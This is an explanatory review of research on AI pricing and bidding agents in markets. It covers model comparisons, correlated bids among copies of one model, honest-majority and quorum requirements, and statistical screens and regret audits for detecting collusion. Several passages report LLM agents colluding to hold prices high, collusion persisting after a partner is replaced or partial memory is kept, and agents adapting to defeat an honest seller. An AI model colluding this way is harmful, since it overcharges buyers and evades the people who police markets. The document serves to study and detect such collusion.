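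Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the four-model market, Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 to 0.12, although Lee says the order is the same. Economists call the pattern price leadership, in which one firm holds a high price and others take its customers by charging slightly less. When Bichler and colleagues mixed agents with different set-ups, they also saw some hold a high price that others undercut. Lee expects the ranking of these models to go out of date quickly.

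### Why similar bids are not proof of collusion

The pricing experiments measure how high prices are, while *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents' bids move together. Xu and colleagues gave 20 models from 19 developers three prompts each, and the resulting 60 agents bid in 200 rounds of a first-price auction in which the highest bid wins. The researchers then predicted each agent's bids from six features of the orders on sale, such as size and urgency, and correlated the prediction errors across agents.

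This step removes similarities that come from visible facts. When the prediction used only two features, the correlation was 0.110 between agents on the same model and 0.023 between agents on different models. With all six features and a more flexible formula, the correlations fell to 0.053 and 0.0001. These results are for a temperature of 0.3, and the next table shows the stricter measure at every temperature tested.

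| Temperature | Same model, different prompts | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.001 |

The correlation between copies is clearly above zero only at temperature 0.3, where the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.030 to 0.078. At temperature 0 the interval includes zero. The downward trend is unlikely to be chance, and it supports Cao and Hu's assumption that less randomness makes copies more alike. But a correlation of 0.053 is small. In the simple version of their model, it would favour high prices only if *r* were above about 1.90, meaning a seller would gain almost nothing by undercutting. The comparison is rough, because a bid in an auction is not a choice between two prices.

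Correlated bids do not by themselves show collusion. Honest suppliers all bid more when steel gets more expensive. Two copies that overlook the same clause in a tender will both bid too little, which benefits the buyer. Copies can also charge the same low price, as in the DeepSeek markets where prices settled near the competitive level. When members of a bidding ring take turns winning, however, their bids move in opposite directions. In a live auction market, Xu and colleagues also found correlations far stronger than 0.053 among bidders they could not link to a common operator.

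One can distinguish accidental similarity from coordination by asking what an agent would bid if its rival ran on a different model. Two copies that bid alike only because they share a quirk would each bid the same against any rival. A colluding agent bids less aggressively because it expects its rival to do the same, and it would change its bid if it no longer expected this.

Accidental similarity can still cost the buyer money. Suppose two suppliers' bids are normally distributed, each with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. If the bids are independent, the lower one averages 67.2. If they are always identical, it averages 70, even though neither supplier's average bid has changed. With a correlation of 0.053 between the bids, the buyer pays only about 0.08 more on average than with independent bids.

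### When diversity helps

A different model helps customers when it competes harder than the one it replaces. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, an impatient agent or a Q-learning program lowered prices. DeepSeek also lowered prices when it replaced two of the four Claude sellers in Lee's market. But replacing two of the four DeepSeek sellers with Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82. A rule requiring rivals to use different vendors would allow both the change that lowered prices and the one that raised them.

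Firms that choose models for profit might even arrive at a mix that keeps prices high. In Lee's market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59. Neither pair would have gained by switching to the other model, because the DeepSeek pair's index would have fallen to 0.72 and the Gemini pair's to 0.24. This is only suggestive, since Lee did not test what happens when a single firm switches.

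In sealed tenders, using different models gives some protection against shared bidding quirks, since Xu and colleagues found almost no leftover correlation between them. Varying the prompts was not enough, as copies of one model bid alike even with different prompts. Using several models may do less to prevent shared mistakes about costs. Xu and colleagues cite Spiro (2026), who found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three independently developed models. They suggest that models agree more on forecasts because forecasts, unlike bids, have a right answer that competent models all approach. Estimating a job's cost is closer to forecasting, so suppliers whose agents run on unrelated models could still all misjudge the same job in the same direction.

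## How many honest participants does a market need, and how does the number change when agents are copies?

One honest supplier is enough to stop a bidding ring from charging the full reserve price, but keeping the price close to the competitive level takes about five or six honest suppliers out of ten. In other tasks, a single liar can distort an average, while a median stays reliable if the majority is honest. A group that keeps its own records without a trusted auctioneer needs more than two-thirds of its members to be sound. These counts become unreliable when several participants are copies of one model, because copies may fail together.

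### Honest outsiders facing a ring

Suppose *n* suppliers have costs drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and they compete in a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1. Of these, *m* are honest outsiders who bid their costs. The rest form a ring that enters only its lowest-cost member, who also bids its cost. The buyer receives *m* + 1 bids and pays the second-lowest.

To find the average price, remove each bid in turn and note the lowest bid that remains. Removing the lowest bid leaves the second-lowest, and removing any of the other *m* bids leaves the lowest. The results therefore add up to the second-lowest bid plus *m* times the lowest, which means that

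price = sum of the results − *m* × lowest bid.

The lowest of *j* costs averages 1/(*j* + 1). The lowest bid is the lowest of all *n* costs, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). Without the ring's bid, the lowest comes from the *m* outsiders and averages 1/(*m* + 1). Without a given outsider's bid, it is the lowest of *n* − 1 costs and averages 1/*n*. The average price is therefore

1/(*m* + 1) + *m*/*n* − *m*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*m* + 1) + *m*/(*n*(*n* + 1)).

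The table applies this to ten suppliers. Since *N* honest bidders produce an average price of 2/(*N* + 1), each price corresponds to an effective number of independent participants equal to 2/price − 1.

| Honest outsiders (of 10 suppliers) | Average price | On the scale from 50 to 110 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no ring) | 0.18 | 60.9 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 61.8 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 62.7 | 8.4 |
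| 3 | 0.28 | 66.6 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 71.1 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 80.5 | 2.9 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 110 | 1 |

The first outsider lowers the price by almost 30 on the scale from 50 to 110, and the sixth lowers it by less than 1.

The number of honest suppliers a buyer needs also depends on the price it is aiming for. With five honest outsiders, the average price is 0.21 in a market of ten suppliers and 0.17 in a market of a hundred, so a buyer with a fixed budget mainly needs a certain number of outsiders. But if all hundred suppliers were honest, the price would be 0.02, so a buyer that wants to stay near the competitive price in a large market needs a certain share of the suppliers to be honest. If half are honest, the price is about 25 per cent above the competitive level.

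These figures apply to second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, outsiders who know about the ring would raise their bids, while ring members would be tempted to undercut the ring's chosen bidder.

### If the copies of each model form a ring

Suppose all ten suppliers use AI agents, and the copies of each model form a ring that competes with the other models' rings. The method of removing one bid at a time also works here. With *n* suppliers and *g* models, the average price is the sum of 1/(*n* − *k* + 1) over the models, minus (*g* − 1)/(*n* + 1), where *k* is the number of copies of each model.

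| Models behind ten suppliers | Average price | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one supplier each | 0.18 | 10 |
| Five, two suppliers each | 0.19 | 9.4 |
| Two, five suppliers each | 0.24 | 7.3 |
| Two, one with nine suppliers | 0.51 | 2.9 |
| One | 1.00 | 1 |

In this worst case for copies, the buyer gains most from adding a second model, especially if the suppliers split evenly between the two. Adding more models after that helps little, as long as the rings do not collude with each other.

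Copies could also have the same costs, for example if the agents sell their own work. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions in which language models bid and each model's value depends on the query. For a given query, the models' values are close to independent, except that near-duplicate models have almost perfectly correlated values. Identical costs do not harm the buyer as a ring does. If ten honest bidders form five pairs, each sharing one cost, the cheapest pair bids the price down to its own cost, which averages 0.17, slightly less than the 0.18 the buyer would pay with ten unrelated bidders.

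### When the buyer does not know who is honest

A buyer choosing among vendors' agents can usually only guess how likely each model is to collude. Suppose each model has a 0.2 probability of being dishonest, independently of the others, and that a model's copies are either all honest or all dishonest. The 0.2 is invented, and the assumption about copies is a strong one.

The number of models doesn't change the average of eight honest bidders out of ten, but it does change the risk of having fewer than five. That takes at least six dishonest models when the ten bidders run on ten unrelated models, but only three when they are five models with two copies each. The last column of the table assumes that all dishonest bidders join one ring, whichever model they use.

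| Models behind ten bidders | Chance of fewer than five honest bidders | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Ten, one bidder each | 0.6% | 0.186 |
| Five, two bidders each | 5.8% | 0.190 |
| Two, five bidders each | 4.0% | 0.224 |
| One | 20% | 0.345 |

In the middle column, two models look safer than five only because the cut-off is five honest bidders, exactly the number left if one of the two models is dishonest. If the buyer needed six, the chance of falling short would rise to 36 per cent with two models but stay at 5.8 per cent with five. The average price is a better guide because it does not depend on a cut-off.

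Real copies are unlikely to be all honest or all dishonest, since the experiments on pricing agents found that prompts change how a model behaves. If a common cause determines whether all ten copies are honest half the time, and each copy's honesty is determined independently the other half, the chance of fewer than five honest bidders is about 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent when all ten always act alike.

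Honest participants may not stay honest. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an agent that had started colluding under a reward remained collusive after its partner was replaced. While the reward remained, collusion formed again with the newcomer, even when it ran on a different model. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but partial memory often kept it going. A buyer that replaces one member of a ring may therefore gain an honest participant only briefly.

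### Averages, medians and votes

Buyers also pool reports, for instance to estimate a reasonable cost before setting a reserve price. Suppose five agents would honestly estimate the cost of a standard job at 76, 78, 80, 82 and 84. The mean and the median are both 80. If the first agent reports 176 instead, the mean rises to 100 but the median only to 82. If the second also reports 176, the median rises to 84, which is still an honest agent's estimate. If the third does the same, the median becomes 176.

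The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the agents lie, so a buyer needs 2*f* + 1 reports to withstand *f* liars. No number of honest reports fully protects a mean, because a liar can always choose a more extreme figure.

Even if all five agents are honest, the median fails when three of them run on a model that overlooks a clause in the tender, because the median is then one of their mistaken figures. An honest majority is also hard to count on when all five agents work for suppliers that would profit from a higher reserve price.

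When a buyer cannot check the answers, it can pay agents for agreeing with the majority. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) studies this approach for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building site needs deep foundations. Agents in the majority share a reward, and those in the minority share a penalty. An agent can report what its own evidence indicates, or skip the work and give the answer that seemed more likely beforehand.

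The analysis requires a majority of agents to report their evidence, so at most two out of five or four out of ten may do otherwise. A majority is not always enough. When five of eleven agents ignored their evidence and the evidence was wrong 45 per cent of the time, no ratio of reward to penalty met the mechanism's conditions for making honest work worthwhile. A suitable ratio did exist when four of ten agents ignored their evidence and the error rate was 10 per cent.

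Chen and Golab also assume that agents' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and they do not model collusion. Copies can break the independence assumption. If a majority agreed on a false answer, the mechanism would reward them for it.

### Agreement without a trusted auctioneer

Some markets for agents may have no trusted auctioneer, so the participants must agree on which bids arrived in time and who won. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the two standard requirements. A group needs 2*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* that only stop working, and 3*f* + 1 to withstand *f* that may behave in any way, including telling different members different things.

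An example shows where the second number comes from. Suppose a group has ten members, three of them faulty, and a result becomes final when seven members sign it. Any two sets of seven signers share at least four members, so at least one shared member is sound and would not sign two conflicting results. The seven sound members can also finalise a result if the faulty ones refuse to sign. With nine members, only six are certain to sign, so the rule can require only six signatures. Two sets of six might share only the three faulty members, and the group could then approve two different winners.

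The requirement stops members from approving conflicting results, but they could still all approve the same false one. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, study members that follow the voting rules but misjudge what they are voting on. Let *e* be the most rule-following members that might approve the same false result, and *u* the most that might fail to support a true one, apart from rare cases whose probability the designer chooses. With *N* members and *f* arbitrarily faulty ones, the number of signatures *q* must satisfy

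*q* > *f* + *e*, 2*q* − *N* > *f* and *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*.

The first condition keeps false results from passing, the second prevents conflicting results, and the third lets true results pass. Together they require *N* to be greater than both 2*f* + *e* + *u* and 3*f* + 2*u*.

Suppose one member may be arbitrarily faulty and four others are copies that might all misjudge the same cost claim, in either direction. Then *f* = 1 and *e* = *u* = 4, so the group needs 12 members and seven signatures. Without the copies' shared errors, four members would be enough. He and Yu also give a more cautious rule that treats every mistaken member as arbitrarily faulty and requires 3(*f* + *e*) + 1 members, or 16 here.

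The eight members added to the original four must not share the copies' flaw. He and Yu prove that if the copies alone can supply enough signatures, the chance of approving a false result is at least the chance that the copies' shared flaw appears. If the flaw appears in 2 per cent of cases, that minimum stays at 2 per cent even after a hundred more copies are added.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, say that the 3*f* + 1 rule assumes independent failures, an unsafe assumption for members that share a model. However, the rule holds for any *f* faulty members, even if they conspire. Independence matters for estimating how large *f* could be. Without better evidence, their system treats the errors of same-model members as highly and possibly perfectly correlated, and it selects a more varied group. In tests on changes to computer infrastructure, the system cut approvals of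 unsafe changes from 18.5 per cent with one agent to 0.3 per cent. The tests did not involve cost reports or bids.

Groups of language-model agents can sometimes withstand more faulty members than the classical rule allows. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems maintained consensus in most network layouts with up to six malicious members, or 85.7 per cent of the group. This is probably because an honest agent can work through a mathematics problem itself and reject a wrong answer. An agent cannot check a rival's private cost this way, so a market should not rely on this extra tolerance.

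### The effective number of correlated reports

Correlated errors are often partial, so a buyer may want to know how many independent reports a group of similar agents is worth. Suppose *n* reports have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation *r*. The variance of their average is the variance of one error times

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

Independent reports would give 1/*n*. The correlated reports are therefore worth

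*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives for votes. If *r* is 0, all *n* reports count, and if *r* is 1, they are worth one. For any positive *r*, the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, however many reports the buyer collects.

Researchers have measured this mainly for panels of models that label or grade text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families with human labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten open-weight models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping.

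| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than its best member (71.8 per cent). Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

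Mixing model families helped only a little in *SynthAVE*, where the error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those correlations, reports from any number of models would be equivalent to at most about 1.9 independent reports within a family, or 2.9 across families. A buyer pooling cost estimates could do even worse. At the correlation of about 0.77 that Xu and colleagues cite for forecasting errors, ten unrelated models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. None of these figures transfers directly to procurement, because labelling text is a different task from estimating costs.

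### Where the effective number misleads

In the formula, *r* must be the correlation between agents' errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns against mixing cases with different true answers. If a buyer compared agents' reports across cheap and expensive jobs, the reports would rise and fall together because the jobs differ. The errors should also have similar variances. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that if they do not, the formula describes an average of errors rescaled to equal variance, not the average of the raw reports.

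A more serious problem for collusion is that markets with the same effective number can have very different risks. In the earlier example of ten bidders on five models, each model is dishonest with probability 0.2. Only 5 of the 45 pairs of bidders share a model, so the average correlation is 1/9 and the effective number is 5. In a second market of ten bidders, a common event decides everyone's honesty one time in nine, and otherwise each bidder decides separately. Each bidder is still dishonest with probability 0.2, and the effective number is again 5.

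The chance that all ten are dishonest, however, is 0.03 per cent in the first group and 2.2 per cent in the second. A complete ring is about 70 times as likely in the second group, although the usual summary figures are the same for both. He and Yu make this point about voting groups, so they try to measure how often many members fail together.

The formula also describes averages, but an auction price depends on the lowest bids. Suppose ten first-price bids are normally distributed with a mean of 70, a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.4 between each pair. The formula gives an effective number of 2.2. But the lowest of the ten bids averages 64.0, about the same as the lowest of five independent bids, because the bids still differ enough to give the buyer some choice. This comparison keeps the distribution of each bid fixed, so it ignores any change in strategy.

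Some markets set prices in a way that falls between averaging and an auction. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents trade on the answers to yes-or-no questions, and agents that have been accurate have more money to bet. The paper's effective number of forecasters is an approximation, because the formula does not follow from how trades set the price.

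### How many independent sellers can break a high price?

In a repeated pricing market, the relevant participants are sellers that will undercut a high price when that is profitable. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies *N* sellers of identical goods with a cost of 0 and a maximum price of 1. The cheapest seller gets every customer. The AI agents follow equilibrium strategies that may hold the price at 1. A human then takes over one seller's pricing.

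The human follows a no-regret strategy. Over many rounds, such a strategy earns on average nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices. The human can follow it without understanding the agents' strategies.

Suppose ten sellers shared the profit equally, so each earned 0.1 per round. Because the agents' strategies were in equilibrium, the human cannot earn noticeably more than 0.1 by departing from them. The no-regret property then means that no fixed price would have earned more than about 0.1 either. A price of 0.5 would have earned 0.5 whenever every rival charged more, so the rivals can all have charged more than 0.5 in at most 20 per cent of rounds. In general, they can all have charged more than *p* in at most a fraction 0.1/*p* of rounds. Integrating this limit over all prices shows that the lowest price averages at most

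0.1 × (1 + ln 10) = 0.33.

Collina and colleagues' theorem covers any equilibrium, provided that the human replaces a seller whose profit is no higher than the median. The price then falls to the order of (ln *N* + 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of sellers. If the sellers have equal profits, this is the exact limit on the price, which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.06 with a hundred. The limit can be higher when profits are unequal. For example, a median seller among ten could have earned up to 1/6, which gives a limit of 0.47.

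The condition on profit is necessary. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the most profitable seller already serves the whole market at a price just under 1. If a human replaces that seller, the price can stay at that level. One human is also reliable protection only if the AI agents don't adapt. If they know about the human and adjust their strategies, the price can stay near 1 however many sellers there are.

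With *M* no-regret sellers, the long-run average price is at most *M*/*e*^(*M* − 1). The table also converts these limits to the market with unit cost 60 and highest price 110.

| No-regret sellers | Highest possible average price | With cost 60 and ceiling 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 70.0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 64.6 |

This result requires no assumptions about the other sellers, so it holds even if they adapt. The limit is the same with ten sellers as with a thousand, and Collina and colleagues show that it cannot be lowered in general.

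Copies of one pricing program would each count as a no-regret seller, as long as each copy has little regret. Many programs would not qualify, including the two copies of UCB that kept prices near the ceiling in Bichler and colleagues' experiment. A person who matches the market leader's price would not qualify either. The model leaves out differences in products and costs, which Collina and colleagues list among its limitations.

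### Ten sellers on two models

Sellers that are copies of one agent can make a high price easier to sustain if they refuse to undercut one another. For ten independent sellers of identical goods, the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting only if a dollar of next-period profit is worth at least 90 cents to each seller today (δ ≥ 0.9).

Suppose two models run five sellers each, and copies of a model never undercut one another. A seller cannot cut its price alone, because it would take customers from its own copies. All five copies would have to cut together, which would raise their combined share of the profit from half to all of it. The condition for sustaining collusion is then the same as for two sellers, so δ need only be 0.5.

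At an annual interest rate of 10 per cent, ten independent suppliers could barely sustain collusion in a yearly tender (δ = 0.91). Two groups of copies could sustain it even if the tender were held only every seven years (δ = 0.51).

A single independent seller can undo much of this effect. If one model runs nine of the ten sellers and the tenth decides for itself, the tenth seller earns 10% of the profit and could take all of it by undercutting the others. The minimum δ needed to deter it is again 0.9. The nine copies could respond by charging slightly more and letting the tenth seller serve more customers. If they gave it half the market, the minimum δ would return to 0.5, and customers would still pay the high price.

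The effect is similar when products differ. In the four-seller market that Lee used, each seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price, and a seller that undercuts alone can earn about 0.36. The minimum δ is 0.56. If two models each ran two sellers and maximised that pair's combined profit, the minimum would fall to 0.38. Even without any threats, the competitive price in a single encounter would rise from 1.33 to 1.49, because the sellers in each pair would stop competing with each other.

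The assumption that copies never undercut each other is an extreme case. Lee's DeepSeek markets show this, as do the five copies in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that never settled on a common price.

### Counting decision-makers instead of bidders

As of October 2026, no published paper appears to calculate how many honest participants a market needs when some of its agents run on the same model. In the closest work, Xu and colleagues argue that regulators should count the independent decision-makers in a market, because lawful use of several bidding identities can look the same as a conspiracy.

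In one study of 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, tracing 40 bidding identities to 23 operators raised the Herfindahl index by 247.5 per cent. This index is the sum of the squares of the bidders' market shares, and its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized bidders that would produce the same concentration. That number therefore fell by about 71 per cent. Grouping operators that also bid alike brought the increase in the index to 324.5 per cent.

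The same index can be calculated by model instead of by supplier. If ten equal suppliers run on two models, five on each, the index is 0.1 by supplier, equivalent to ten bidders, and 0.5 by model, equivalent to two. The correlation formula also gives an effective number of two if copies make identical errors and different models' errors are unrelated.

Counting all copies of a model as one bidder would often give too low a number. At the correlation of 0.053 that Xu and colleagues measured between copies' bids, ten copies would count as nearly seven independent bidders when bids are averaged. But that correlation does not show whether the copies would collude if they met repeatedly. To get a count for its own tender, a buyer would have to ask suppliers which models they use, then test whether copies compete under that tender's rules.

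## How are collusion and false cost reports detected?

Buyers and competition authorities can look for collusion in the bids, in the records of a pricing program, or in the messages and notes that agents write. A statistical test of bids or prices, which economists call a screen, picks out markets that deserve investigation but rarely proves collusion, partly because most markets have none. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a bidding ring, and a screen flags 90 per cent of those markets and 5 per cent of the others. It flags 18 markets with a ring and 49 without, so nearly three in four of its flags are false alarms.

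### Losing bids that do not follow costs

Members of a bidding ring who have agreed to lose must make up their bids, and those bids may not follow costs as real ones do. Porter and Zona (1993) looked for this pattern in state highway contracts in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*. On most jobs, one ring member bid seriously and several others submitted higher, phony bids. Among firms outside the ring, the bids and their ranking followed measures of cost, but the ranking of the ring's higher bids did not.

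The test makes two estimates of how much a cost factor, such as distance from the site, affects a firm's rank in the auction. One uses only the identity of the lowest bidder, and the other uses the whole ranking. If the bids are honest, the two estimates should be similar, because a firm whose location helps it win should also come second more often than fourth. In a bidding ring, distance may help predict the winner but not the order of the losers.

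An analyst needs every bid, including the losing ones, and a measure of each firm's costs. Porter and Zona could also compare the ring with outsiders, which would be impossible if every bidder belonged to the ring. If the analyst leaves out an important cost factor, such as how busy each crew is, honest losing bids can also look arbitrary.

### Bids that move together

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, proposed two tests that do not require a list of suspects. In one, the test of independence, the analyst predicts each bid from public information, such as distance, spare capacity and an engineer's cost estimate. If firms compete and their private costs are independent, the prediction errors of any two firms should be uncorrelated.

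The exchangeability test checks whether a firm responds to its rivals' costs or to their identities. Suppose a paving firm bids lower when rival A is close to the site, but not when rival B is equally close. If A and B have similar costs, the firm may be choosing not to compete with B.

Bajari and Ye applied both tests to 495 contracts for seal coating, an oil and gravel treatment that makes roads last longer, in Minnesota and the Dakotas from 1994 to 1998. Most pairs of firms passed. The largest firm failed at least one test with each of two rivals. The largest firm's owner had received a prison sentence for bid rigging in the 1980s, and a court had fined the owner of one of those rivals.

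Yet Bajari and Ye's final calculation favoured competition with a probability close to 1. They had asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were plausible, and collusion by either pair of firms would have implied much higher margins. The contractors ran leading firms in the same industry, so they may not have been neutral judges of a normal margin. Bajari and Ye do not treat the result as proof of either competition or collusion.

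The tests can flag honest firms. Seven firms form 21 pairs, so a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would flag about one pair by chance. Two firms may also make similar bids because they got a quote from the same subcontractor or use copies of the same model. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.053 between copies, but that would be two standard errors from zero after about 1,400 shared auctions.

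A firm that passes the tests may still be colluding. Bajari and Ye show that bids and public cost data can rule out their model of competition but can never rule out collusion. If the cost measures never vary, the same bids are consistent with both competition and a collusive ring that leaves out at least one firm.

### How far apart the bids are

A variance screen needs only the bids. It measures how spread out they are, usually by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. The five honest first-price bids of 70, 78, 86, 94 and 102 give a ratio of 0.15. If a ring bids 105 and adds cover bids of 106, 107, 108 and 109, the ratio drops to 0.015.

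Honest suppliers with similar costs also bid close together. If five suppliers had costs of 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72 and used the same bidding formula as before, the ratio would be 0.016. A sudden fall in the spread, with no change in costs, is therefore better evidence of collusion than a low spread alone.

A bidding ring can also leave a gap between the winning bid and the rest. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) found that Japanese auctions tended to have surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning bid, so the winner could often have asked for more and still won.

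One such auction is weak evidence, because the winner did not know the other bids, but the pattern becomes hard to explain over many auctions. Suppose a supplier with a cost of 60 wins at 70 and considers adding 2 to all its bids. It would earn 12 instead of 10 on each contract it still won, so its total profit would rise if it lost fewer than one in six of its contracts.

If a rival bid was within 2 of only 2 per cent of the supplier's winning bids, raising its bids by 2 would be profitable unless its margin was at least 98. For a winning bid of 70, that margin would require a cost of −28. A cost can't be negative, so no possible cost explains the bidding, and the analyst does not need to know the supplier's actual cost.

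The test needs all the bids from many auctions. It allows for almost any pattern of costs and information, so bidders should not fail it merely because they share a data source. But it assumes that bidders who aren't colluding would notice when a different bid would earn them more. A language-model agent that habitually bids too low could therefore fail without colluding, and only its own principal would lose money.

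### Who wins when the bids nearly tie

Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe tests based on near-ties. In some Japanese auctions, the reserve price is secret, and firms bid again if nobody meets it. If the two lowest bids nearly tie in the first round, each of those firms should have close to an even chance of being lower in the second. In data from 2003 to 2005, the firm with the lowest first bid stayed lowest more than 95 per cent of the time, however close the first-round bids were. The firms in second and third place swapped positions about half the time. A bidding ring that has already chosen its winner explains this contrast, which differences in cost do not.

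A second test checks whether near-tie winners and losers differ in some other characteristic, such as incumbency. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, agreed to let each school district's current milk supplier keep its contract. Incumbents often win in honest markets too, perhaps because they are closer to the schools, but an honest incumbent in a near-tie should be about as likely to lose as to win. The table gives approximate values from Chassang and Kawai's chart.

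| School milk auctions | Incumbents among near-tie winners | Incumbents among near-tie losers |
|---|---|---|
| Around Cincinnati | 80% | 20% |
| Outside Cincinnati | 50% | 43% |

The test rejects competition only around Cincinnati. This is a useful check of the method because other evidence shows that the dairies colluded.

The same comparison can detect bid rotation. Firms may take turns winning without colluding, because a firm that has just won several contracts may bid higher while its crews are busy. Under competition, though, near-tie winners should have won about as much work recently as near-tie losers. In Japanese public works auctions, the winners had won noticeably less. The main limitation is the amount of data, since the analyst can use only close auctions. The incumbency test also requires recurring contracts, which made up less than 5 per cent of the Japanese sample.

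A buyer can learn more by changing the rules and watching how prices respond. When Japan's infrastructure ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price, competitive bidders should have raised their prices, but prices fell. Chassang and Kawai attribute this to weaker discipline among cartel members, who could no longer be sure that their chosen firm would win. Minimum prices also led to lower bids in auctions that were probably rigged, apparently because the cartel could no longer threaten a deep price war.

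Firms may still be colluding even if their results on a collusion screen improve. Kawai and Nakabayashi found that firms began to pass their test for bid rigging after an intervention, although other evidence suggested that they were still colluding.

### Checking whether a seller passed up profit

A pricing program can set thousands of prices and record how it chose each one. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes using these records to calculate a seller's regret, which is the extra profit it could have earned at other prices, holding its rivals' prices fixed. An independent seller should learn to earn this profit, while a colluding seller keeps forgoing it.

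Their example has two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, then buys whichever offers the better deal, or nothing. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers collude at 0.60 and 0.66. The table shows what the first seller would earn at different prices while its rival charges 0.66.

| First seller's price | Share of customers who buy | Profit per customer, cost 0.10 | Profit per customer, cost 0.26 |
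|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 44.2% | 0.177 | 0.106 |
| 0.52 | 42.2% | 0.177 | 0.110 |
| 0.60 | 34.2% | 0.171 | 0.116 |
| 0.66 | 28.2% | 0.158 | 0.113 |

At its true cost of 0.10, the seller earns 0.171 per customer but could have earned 0.177 by charging 0.52. Its regret is therefore about 0.006 per customer.

Hartline and colleagues use a strict version called calibrated regret. Let *u*ₜ(*p*) be the profit that price *p* would have earned in round *t*, and *p*ₜ the price that the seller charged. For a replacement rule σ, which swaps each price for another, the average gain over *T* rounds is

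(1/*T*) × the sum over all rounds of [*u*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − *u*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

Calibrated regret is the largest gain any such rule could have produced. A seller passes the audit if its regret is close to zero.

The replacement rule matters when a seller charges different customers different prices. Suppose the first seller can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns 0.178 per customer, slightly more than any single price would have. But replacing only the 0.66 price with 0.60 would have raised its profit to 0.191, so the strict test detects the problem.

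The audit doesn't penalise sellers just because their prices move together. Two hotels that both charge more on weekdays can pass, because each is responding to higher demand. But a seller that keeps its price high for fear of a price war fails, since the calculation holds the rival's prices fixed. If one seller keeps its price high and another profitably undercuts it, the undercutter can pass while the price leader fails.

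### What the regret audit needs and when it errs

Nobody observes how many customers would have bought at a price the seller did not charge. The seller therefore has to occasionally charge other prices at random and record the probability of each. If it charges 0.52 in 5 per cent of rounds, the auditor multiplies sales at that price by 20 to estimate what total sales would have been if it had charged 0.52 in every round.

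Small gains take a lot of data to detect. In the example, the difference between the profits at 0.60 and 0.52 is only about two standard errors after 10,000 customers at each price. The method therefore suits a busy online shop much better than a tender held once a year.

A language-model agent that outputs only a price does not report the probabilities that the audit uses. Bichler and colleagues asked agents for probabilities over a list of prices, and those agents would be easier to audit. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) suggest in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that the probabilities can be estimated from how often each price occurs in a short period, provided that the program changes its behaviour slowly.

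They also relax the requirement that a seller sometimes charge every possible price. For a price the seller never charged, their audit uses the highest sales consistent with the data. A seller can therefore avoid prices below its cost, which could not have been profitable at any level of demand.

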